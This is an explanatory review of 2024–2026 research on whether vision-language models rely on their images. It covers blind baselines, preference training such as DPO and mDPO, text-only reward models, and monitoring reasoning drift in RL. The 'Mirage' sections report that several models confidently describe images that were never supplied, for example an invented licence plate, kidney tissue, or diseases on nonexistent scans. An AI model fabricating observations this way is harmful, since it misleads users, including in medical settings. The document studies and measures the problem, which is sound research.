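A model's text-only accuracy can hide the fact that it gives the same answer every time. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a LLaVA model scored 94% on 300 yes/no questions with the image and 50% without it. Removing the image made the model answer "no" to every question, which the score alone doesn't distinguish from random guessing.

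A blank image keeps the input format but still affects a model's behavior. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how adding an image changes a model's readiness to refuse a request. Across 22 settings, the effect of a blank image correlated at 0.97 with the effect of an everyday photograph, while text of the same length mostly had no such effect. Comparing a photograph with no image can therefore mix the effect of the photograph's content with the effect of including any image.

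*Multimodal QUD* (2026) studied a model that writes questions about figures in scientific papers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the reference question a higher probability with a wrong figure from the same paper than with no figure. After fine-tuning, the right figure raised that probability and a wrong one lowered it, compared with no figure. Only the second result shows that the model's predictions depend on which figure it gets.

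### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues studied what models do when someone asks about an image but doesn't supply one. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories. When asked "What is the license plate number shown?", Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate with the number BYR 3342. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

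The models, which also included Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

Telling the models to rely on visual evidence made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages in 90% to 100% of cases, perhaps because the instruction implies that there is an image. Developers often add such instructions to improve accuracy, but doing so may make a failed upload harder to notice. The models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than when accessed directly, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment raised the rate again.

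Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using prompts that falsely stated an image was attached. The model reported diseases far more often than normal findings. This result shows what the model invents when it has been misled, but not how often it would invent findings without the false statement.

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks without their images. They report that models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and that accuracy without the images was larger than the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. The counts they published for three of the benchmarks don't fully support this. The table gives percent accuracy without and with the image.

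| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 47.9 / 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 / 63.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 49.6 / 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 / 68.8 | 37.9 / 77.8 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

In these results, the models kept 47% to 75% of their accuracy without the image, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy more than doubled with the image on two of the three benchmarks. Guessing would score 20% to 25% on these questions. Accuracy without the image is well above that in most cases, so the text contains useful clues.

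A model trained to find such clues can do even better. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat much larger vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The other models had no such training on this benchmark, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they interpret images. But the result shows that a model can beat experts on a visual benchmark without seeing any images.

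Blind accuracy also depends on what the model is told. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. They conclude that the model operates in different modes when it guesses and when it answers as if an image were present. The notice could also have made the model more cautious. In either case, a blind test that tells the model the image is missing may underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

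Asadi and colleagues clean a benchmark by removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark. Some were removed because of lucky guesses, since three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions. The filter also distorts scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, below random guessing, because the filter had removed every question it had guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

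### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also answer from the text when the image is present, but its answer would then look like any other. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of this in models' internal activations. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations to tell mirage-like answers from others.

To get labels for training a probe, they had each model answer every question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity above 0.7), they labelled the response with the image as mirage-like. If the model objected to the missing image, they labelled it as not mirage-like. They set the remaining cases aside as ambiguous.

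The label is only a proxy for whether a model uses the image. Suppose a model uses an X-ray to conclude that there is no fracture. If "no fracture" is also its best guess without the X-ray, the answer is labeled mirage-like even though the model used the image. Conversely, a model that responds to a missing image by requesting it may make little use of the image once it is provided.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also paraphrased each question and looked for pairs in which only one wording led to a mirage-like response. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic. On these pairs, linear probes on the activations were right 72% of the time for a 2-billion-parameter Ovis model and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that read only the text of the responses reached 65% and 52%. The activations seem to contain somewhat more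 information about the label than the text does.

Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 92% and 77%. These results are less impressive than they sound because the label comes from comparing the two responses. If only one response contains a refusal, the activations will differ for that reason alone.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the visual input. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on radiology questions, whose wording gave little clue to the answer. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers would change.

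### Why ignoring the image can cost so little

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October, trace mirages to the training objective. Models normally learn by minimising their log loss on the correct answers. Write $V$ for the image, $Q$ for the question and $A$ for the answer. The lowest possible loss is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both the question and the image. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest possible loss is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference between them is

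$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

If the answer and the image have little mutual information once the question is known, a model that ignores every image can have nearly the lowest possible loss.

In the original VQA dataset, 98% of the questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes". A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 has an average loss of 0.14 bits per question, so reading every image perfectly could reduce the loss by only 0.14 bits. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could reduce the loss by a full bit.

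However, as long as the image adds any information, the best possible model uses it, even if a model that ignores the image can reach a nearly minimal loss. Whether training produces the best possible model depends on other things, such as how easily the model learns from images. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the language part of the model, which has already been trained extensively, reduces the loss first and leaves the visual part with little to learn from.

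They also point out that training data normally contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't constrain how the model responds to them. They suggest that the model then answers as if it had been given the most likely image for the question. A model could therefore use every real image well and still invent one when none is given, so a high mirage rate doesn't prove that a model ignores the images it gets.

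Ahmed and colleagues measured how much images help by giving five models about 4,750 questions from ten domains, with and without the images. Images raised accuracy most where the answer is written in the image, by 77.3 percentage points for scanned documents and 75 for text in photographs. The gain was 36 points for chest radiographs and 1.2 points, the smallest, for expert medical questions from MedXpertQA-MM.

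As Ahmed and colleagues stress, these gains don't measure the mutual information in the formula. They depend on the models and the test conditions. On MedXpertQA-MM, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested gained 17 to 40 points from the images. Ahmed and colleagues had limited most answers to 128 tokens, which cut off some longer ones, and GPT-5.5 often returned nothing.

The training experiments support the idea that models need examples of invalid images. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given blank images, wrong images of the same kind or unrelated images, an AI judge counted mirages in 45% of its answers. After fine-tuning on ordinary questions with the right images, accuracy on valid images rose from 49% to 56%, but the mirage rate rose to 96%. Adding blank images, with a refusal as the target answer, eliminated mirages on blank images but left them at 92% on both kinds of wrong image. When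 the training data covered all three kinds, the overall rate fell to 6%, but the model also declined to answer 22% of questions with valid images. The judge tends to overcount mirages, but human labels on a sample also showed a large reduction after this kind of training.

### People and models on the same questions

In November, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, with each question reduced to two options. When the image was withheld, 12 models received only the text, and the eight that require an image received a plain grey one. Accuracy was 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it, so the text alone revealed little about the answers to these questions.

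The CLIP-B/16 model scored 57% with the image and 49% without it. Its blind accuracy was at chance, so the small gain means that the model got little useful information from the images. On a benchmark where blind accuracy is already high, a small gain may mean only that the text was enough to answer the questions.

Participants were right 67% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first group, but only six beat the second. Kang and colleagues did not ask people to answer without an image, so there is no human baseline for the models' accuracy without one.

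Models' errors also help test whether they use the image. The more accurate text-generating models tended to miss the same questions as people who viewed the images at their own pace, even among questions the models had got wrong without the image. This makes it unlikely that the overlap, which was modest, came from models and people making the same guesses from the wording.

### Questions that do not need the image and models that do not use it

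High blind accuracy, like a high response-only baseline, shows that many of the questions can be answered without the missing context. It doesn't show whether the model uses an image when it has one. Testing that requires a new image that changes the correct answer. If the model still answers "yellow" when the banana in the image is green, the image hasn't overridden the model's prior.

In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model fine-tuned on questions about surgery scored 79.4 on identifying the surgeon's action with the image and 72.6 without it, so these questions hardly required the image. When the researchers reworded the questions to remove hints, the model scored only 29.7 with the image. *SurgCheck* treats this as direct causal evidence that the model bypasses the image. The result suggests that the model relies strongly on wording, but the new questions also differed from those it had trained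 on, which alone could have lowered its score. A clearer test would keep the wording the same and show a different action.

None of this evidence shows that preference training is the cause. The models that Goyal and Agrawal tested had no preference training but still relied heavily on language priors. Ahmed and colleagues more than doubled a model's mirage rate by fine-tuning it on ordinary questions and correct answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning encourages mirages, but they tested only finished models.

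## Preference training with and without the image

Whether preference training uses the images in its data can be tested by running the training twice, with and without them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, did this with DPO and gave the first clear account of preference training failing to use images in vision-language models. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of responses by 12 vision-language models. In the run without images, the model learned only from the question and the two responses.

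The test was MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *PEA-DPO*). GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6 and checks it for hallucinations, meaning claims the image doesn't support. The original model averaged 2.11, and DPO with images raised this to 2.28. The blind run, without images, did about as well or slightly better. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO can learn an "unconditional preference", one that disregards the image.

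DPO with images had hardly improved on the original model, so the match is less striking than it sounds. The average score rose by 0.17 points, and the hallucination rate fell from 58% to 56%, or about two answers out of 96. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average is 0.2. That is larger than the gain, so a training run in which the model learned nothing could have produced a similar score.

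The experiment shows that including images in a preference dataset can fail to produce a measurable benefit. DPO's results also did not improve steadily as the number of pairs increased. But results from one small model can't show that DPO generally fails to use images, or that the two runs taught the model the same thing.

### The three parts of mDPO

Wang and colleagues proposed mDPO to make the model learn from the image. The mDPO loss is the sum of three terms. We write $m$ for the image and $q$ for the question, so the context is $(m,q)$.

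The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which compares the chosen and rejected responses for the same image and question. The second keeps the chosen response fixed and compares the original image with a worse one, $m'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(m,q,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(m',q,y_w)\big)$$

This loss falls when the original image makes the chosen response more likely than $m'$ does, relative to the reference model. The comparison uses the same response for both images, so the response's length, tone and format can't lower the loss by themselves.

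The third term is an anchor on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(m,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

The first term depends only on a difference, so it can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. For example, if training makes the chosen response half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the gap between them still grows. The anchor counters this by pushing the implicit reward of the chosen response above $\delta$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.

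The table shows each term's contribution for Bunny. The last column gives the percentage of image descriptions on Object HalBench, another benchmark, that mention an object not in the image.

| Training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucinations | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
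| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison alone helped more than the anchor alone, but using both raised the MMHalBench score by 0.68 over DPO, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. The image comparison depends only on the difference in the response's likelihood under the two images, so the model can satisfy it by making the response unlikely under the worse image. The anchor may teach the model to produce the response under the right image.

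About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one category, questions with a false premise about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model could earn many of these points either by checking the image or by becoming more willing to reject a question's assumptions. On a third benchmark, AMBER, mDPO lowered the share of Bunny's responses with hallucinations from 58.9% to 37.7%, but the share of real objects Bunny mentioned also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model being more cautious.

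The gain was smaller on a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Its MMHalBench score was 2.19 before training, 2.14 after DPO and 2.39 after mDPO.

### Recognising a damaged image

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of choosing $m'$. A random crop of 0–20% of the original image worked best. An unrelated image gave a similar MMHalBench score (2.81), but hallucinations on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

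A cropped image may also be easy to recognise for the wrong reason. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, argue that a model can learn to reject unrealistic images without checking the details that the response mentions. The decomposition of a score into a context effect $a$, a response effect $b$ and an interaction $c$ shows how. With the question held fixed, the difference between the two images is

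$$r(m,y) - r(m',y) = \big[a(m) - a(m')\big] + \big[c(m,y) - c(m',y)\big]$$

The part of the score that depends only on the response cancels, but the part that depends only on the context remains. A model can therefore lower the loss by scoring every response lower by the same amount when the image is damaged, which leaves the reward gap between any two responses unchanged. A DPO-trained model can't make every response less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one, but it can make all the ordinary answers less likely and move the probability to something else, such as a refusal.

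A related problem comes from the formula behind DPO, where the term $\beta \log Z$ cancels when two responses share a context. Here the contexts differ, but the image-comparison loss still leaves out the difference $\beta \log Z(m,q) - \beta \log Z(m',q)$. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes this difference as an uncontrolled offset that moves the decision boundary by a different amount for each example. The loss can still be useful for training, but it isn't the exact loss for a Bradley-Terry preference between two images.

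Wu and colleagues instead use two images with two responses, $y$ and $y'$, each of which matches one image. They train the model to favour the matching image for both responses. Adding the two differences gives

$$\big[r(m,y) - r(m',y)\big] + \big[r(m',y') - r(m,y')\big] = D_1 - D_2 = 2H$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the reward gaps between $y$ and $y'$ under the two images, and $H$ is the context-dependent component from the reversal pairs. Lowering the reward of both responses by the same amount under one image now helps with one response and hurts equally with the other. The missing $Z$ terms also cancel in the sum, but they still affect each half of the loss.

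In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared damaged images with real alternatives. Their model answers multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours. They paired real slides from different patients at the same hospital who had the same type of cancer but opposite findings in their pathology reports, such as dead tissue present in one and absent in the other. To make the damaged images, they removed the parts of a slide that showed disease.

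All runs started from the same fine-tuned model and lasted 2,000 steps. Sensitivity, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the total change in the answer probabilities between two real slides with opposite findings. Because a model could react to staining or noise, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a change of answer went in the right direction, where chance would give 50%.

| Further training | Sensitivity | Right direction |
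|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 59.1% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary questions and damaged slides | 0.090 | 60.7% |
| Ordinary questions and real pairs | 0.108 | 65.5% |
| Damaged slides only | 0.067 | 57.7% |
| Real pairs only | 0.190 | 64.8% |

Training only on damaged slides did not make the model more sensitive to real findings, and the small drop in sensitivity is within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned to recognise traces of the removal. That fits the results, but a more direct test would measure whether the model could detect missing tissue. Training on real pairs also had an advantage because the test used the same kind of pairs.

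Sensitivity rose from 0.072 to 0.090 with damaged slides, but the row for ordinary questions shows that two thirds of that increase also occurred without them. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with everyday photographs and eight general models. Ordinary fine-tuning on paired images raised the share of image groups with all answers right by 5 to 10 percentage points, and their preference loss added only a further 0.1 to 4.3 points.

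### Results on other models and data

Later experiments with DPO look better than the one from 2024. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 5,000 examples in which people had marked and corrected specific errors. The table gives MMHalBench scores and hallucination rates. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

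| Model | Before training | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.78 / 51.0% | 3.29 / 37.5% | 2.99 / 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 4.20 / 22.3% | 4.50 / 18.8% | 4.47 / 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.61 / 18.1% | 4.92 / 11.5% | 5.01 / 14.9% |

DPO improved all three models and produced fewer hallucinations than mDPO on each. The researchers kept mDPO's original settings, which may not have suited the new data. Still, the results suggest that DPO's poor performance in 2024 was partly due to the dataset. They don't show whether DPO needed the images, because the researchers didn't include a blind run.

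Feng and colleagues also got good results from comparing responses. Using modified losses and 22,000 preference pairs, they raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score from 2.11 to 2.81 with the response comparison alone, to 2.44 with the image comparison alone, and to 3.02 with both. They also compared the model's internal representations of 200 images with and without important parts masked. The two sets of representations largely overlapped after DPO, but they had already overlapped before it, so preference training did not create this insensitivity to masking.

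DPO can also change how much a model relies on images when the preference labels reward that change. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer factual answers over answers based on misleading images. The model then followed misleading images less overall, but the effect depended on the order of the image and text. Its reliance on images fell only slightly in one order, while its bias towards text grew much stronger in the other.

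### Context Blindness in DPO

In *Context Blindness in DPO* (August 2026), Ko, Park and colleagues studied whether DPO makes use of captions. Each of their examples has an image, a question, an accurate caption, a correct response and a response with a hallucination. They define contextual preference gain (CPG) as the reward gap between the two responses with the caption minus the gap without it, with the image present both times. CPG has the form $D_1 - D_2$, so context effects and response effects both cancel. Unlike in a reversal pair, the same response is better in both contexts.

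Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two variants, then measured CPG on 2,000 of the training examples. The values clustered near zero. Across a range of models, a higher CPG was associated with fewer hallucinations. They conclude that DPO is "context-blind", because its loss never requires the gap to grow when the model gets more helpful context.

This is a fair description of the loss, but a CPG near zero doesn't show that a model ignores captions. The implicit reward is measured relative to the reference model, so CPG equals

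$$\text{CPG} = \beta\,\big(E_{\text{trained}} - E_{\text{reference}}\big)$$

where $E$ is how much the caption raises the log odds of the correct response over the hallucinated one. If a caption makes the odds 20 times higher both before and after training, CPG is exactly zero. If training doubles the effect, CPG is only 0.07 at their setting of $\beta = 0.1$. The measure therefore shows how much training changed the use of captions. A caption may also add little for a model that has already read the same facts from the image.

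The proposed remedy, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. Let $x$ be the full context and $x'$ the context without the caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) - \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(\text{CPG}(x,x')\big) + \lambda_u\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x')$$

The middle term rewards a larger gap when the caption is present. If it were the only term, the model could satisfy it by making its preference worse without the caption. The last term guards against this by training the model to prefer the correct response without the caption too.

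The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations. The rows for DPO use the same preference pairs with and without the captions.

| Training | Qwen2-VL 2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL 2B, AMBER | LLaVA-1.5 7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5 7B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 35.5 | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 6.0 | 39.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| DPO with captions | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 14.9 |
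| C²-DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 13.8 |

C²-DPO reduced hallucinations in every column, with little change in general ability. The headline 36% relative reduction is a drop from 2.5% to 1.6%, or about three descriptions on a benchmark that usually has 300.

The captions made a much larger difference. Adding them to ordinary DPO more than halved the hallucination rate in three of the four columns, which would be unlikely if DPO made no use of context. When Ko and colleagues randomly masked half of the captions during training, Qwen's rate on Object HalBench rose from 2.5% to 13.0% with DPO and from 1.6% to 8.4% with C²-DPO.

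It is also unclear whether C²-DPO works by making the model use captions. Adding only the CPG term to DPO did not improve LLaVA's results and raised Qwen's rate on Object HalBench from 2.5% to 3.5%. With all three terms, the rate was 1.6% whether $x'$ was made by removing the caption, removing the image, or substituting a random caption. On AMBER, removing the caption worked best.

Ko and colleagues therefore extend the 2024 argument about the loss, but they don't replicate the finding about images. They didn't compare ordinary DPO with and without images, and neither of their models is very recent. Together with the reruns on Qwen2.5-VL, their results support the narrower conclusion that DPO doesn't force a model to use its context but can still reduce hallucinations considerably, and that the content of the context can affect what the model learns.

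### Reward models trained on text alone

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller version of the experiment on explicit reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details*. They trained InternVL2-8B on three preference datasets, with and without images, and tested each version with and without them. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V chose the better responses. In POVID, the rejected responses are correct answers with hallucinations added. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's responses. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset used for training.

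| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Text only | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| With images | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

The second row shows that the image is hardly needed to predict these labels. Like a response-only baseline, this result describes the data, although the model here was also given the question. The last row describes the trained model, which lost only 2.8 points on average when its images were removed. It could evidently make most of its choices from the text, but it may still have used the images when it had them.

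Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar data. The models trained with images averaged 91.4% on their own datasets and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID and 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. Length may explain part of this drop, since the chosen response is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but 67.8% of RLHF-V's. The datasets must contain other cues too, because the text-only models remained accurate on test sets balanced for length.

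Li and colleagues then split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model was right. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right than on the pairs it got wrong. This suggests that both kinds of model rely on the same text cues. But two models with the same starting point and training data would share some errors anyway, especially on difficult or mislabelled pairs. Splitting the test set by the errors of a second model trained with images would show how large this overlap normally is.

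Their shortcut-aware training uses a text-only model to decide which examples matter most. Both models train at the same time, and the loss of the model with images gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose the model with images gives the recorded choice a probability of 70%. The pair's weight is 0.13 if the text-only model gives that choice 95%, and 0.82 if it gives it 20%. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text alone doesn't predict the recorded choice, much like the prioritised training of Mao and colleagues. Developers can discard the text-only model after training.

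This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped when the reward models selected the best of 64 answers. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual ability, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Selecting with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selecting with the shortcut-aware one raised it to 44.5.

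These are substantial gains, but they don't establish that the new models use the image more. With reweighting, the models could also have learned text cues that work in several datasets instead of cues that work in only one. Giving the shortcut-aware models the wrong images would help tell these explanations apart.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Wu and colleagues ranked benchmarks by how much a model's score falls when the images are removed, and MMHalBench was among the most dependent on them. Images raised scores on ScienceQA by only about 4%. But a benchmark that requires images can still fail to detect that training changed how a model uses them, especially if, like MMHalBench, it has only 96 questions.

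Two runs can also reach the same average in different ways. Training with images might help one model read details, while blind training might make another more cautious about false premises. If each change adds 0.2 points, the averages are equal although only one model learned from the images. Both models can still use the image-reading ability they had before DPO, so a blind run that does well on a visual benchmark isn't evidence that its model ignores images.

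| Control | What it separates |
|---|---|
| The model before preference training | Equal improvement from no improvement |
| Repeated runs and more test questions | A real difference from noise |
| The same number of ordinary training steps | The preference loss from extra training |
| Training with shuffled images | The content of the images from their mere presence |
| Results for each question | The same improvement from different ones with equal averages |
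| Damage to an irrelevant part of the image | Use of the relevant details from detection of damage |
| Two real images with opposite answers | A correct change of preference from a general reaction to the image |

The original model is needed as a control even when the blind and sighted runs clearly differ, because preference training might have preserved an existing use of images or weakened it. Feng and colleagues provide a useful way to measure this. They split a model's log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one into a part that is present without the image and a part that the image adds:

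$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text part}} + \text{image part}$$

Suppose the text part is 0.5 and the image part is 1.0 before training, and the total rises from 1.5 to 3.5 after training. The improvement came entirely from the text if the image part is still 1.0, and entirely from the image if it has risen to 3.0.

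## Measuring whether generated text depends on the input

Researchers have to examine the text a policy generates to find out whether it depends on the input, because testing the reward model is not enough. A reward model can use its context properly while the policy still writes much the same thing for everyone, and a policy trained on a learned reward that ignores context may still produce text that depends on it. One way to examine the policy is to measure how much can be inferred from its text about the input.

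Let $X$ be the input and $Z$ the output. The entropy $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the output, in bits, for someone who doesn't know the input. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

Mutual information is symmetric in $X$ and $Z$, so it also measures how much the output reveals about the input. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

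Suppose half the users are beginners, half are experts, and all of them ask how to list hidden files. The model can give four different answers, of which two are tutorials and two are one-liners.

| What the model writes | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four answers, equally often, for everyone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either tutorial for beginners, either one-liner for experts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
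| One fixed tutorial for beginners, one fixed one-liner for experts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same tutorial for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the top row gives each user the most varied answers, but its answers don't depend on who asked. Pooling the answers from all users would hide this problem, because the model in the next row produces the same overall mix.

Mutual information does not measure whether the answer suits the user. A model would also score 1 bit if it gave tutorials to experts and one-line answers to beginners, or if it repeated the user's description and then gave everyone the same tutorial.

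### Recovering the input from the output

Nobody can calculate the exact mutual information for long texts, because that would require the probability of every possible text. In *RAGEN-2* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues use a matching test instead. They take $P$ inputs from a training batch and $G$ pieces of reasoning that the model wrote for each. The model calculates how probable each piece is given each of the $P$ inputs, and the test counts how often the true input gives the highest probability. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the input, this happens about $1/P$ of the time, or 12.5% for eight inputs.

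A finer version uses the probabilities themselves:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\left[\log_2 p(Z_{ik} \mid X_i) - \log_2 \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j} p(Z_{ik} \mid X_j)\right]$$

Here $Z_{ik}$ is the $k$-th piece of reasoning for input $X_i$. If a batch has four inputs and a text is eight times as likely under its own input as under each of the others, the text contributes $\log_2(8/2.75)$, or about 1.5 bits. The most it could contribute is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Because this maximum depends on the batch size, estimates from batches of different sizes are not directly comparable.

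The measurement also depends on the choice of inputs, since eight questions on different subjects are easier to tell apart than eight similar mazes. In tasks with several turns, the input also includes everything the agent has already written, so a later passage may match its own input only because it continues the earlier text. Wang and colleagues also calculate versions that use only the first turn, which avoids this problem.

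### Reasoning that loses its connection to the task

Wang and colleagues used seven environments. One is Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible. Another is FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The other five involve school mathematics, an arithmetic game, web search, online shopping and programming. In most experiments, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters for up to 400 rounds, with 16 attempts at each of eight prompts per round. The test covers the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, but not the action.

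Without filtering, the test began to recover the right input less often early in training, before task success declined. Entropy within each input stayed high, so a developer monitoring only entropy and success would have missed the early change. Checking the output format would not have helped either, since some runs with low mutual information still produced almost perfectly formatted answers.

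Mutual information predicted task success better than entropy did, but not very strongly. Across runs with different settings, the best version of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. In some of the Sokoban runs, recovery and success diverged widely. The recovery and entropy values in this table come from the point where success was highest.

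| Prompts used for training | Peak success | Recovery rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Those with the most varied rewards | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
| The same, with a different cutoff rule | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Those selected by the length of the reasoning | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The run with the most recognisable reasoning was the least successful and later collapsed, while the most successful run had the lowest recovery rate. A falling recovery rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but a high one doesn't show that the reasoning is good.

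### Filtering prompts by their rewards

The proposed remedy follows from the explanation that reasoning drifts towards templates when different attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the update from the task reward is at most

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $x$ is the prompt and $C$ is a constant. They also measured the updates. The part from the task reward grew with the variance, while the part from the entropy bonus and the penalty for leaving the reference model stayed about the same.

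The filter ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.5 and four zeros, the filter keeps only the first two. It doesn't use the recovery test, which is only for monitoring training.

In the main comparison, filtering raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. Success hardly changed on the mathematics and arithmetic tasks, where it was already above 90%. Average success rose in all 11 combinations of algorithm, model and type of input, although it fell slightly on some individual tasks. Small differences mean little, because unfiltered Sokoban runs with the same batch layout peaked at 12.9% in one comparison and 15.6% in another.

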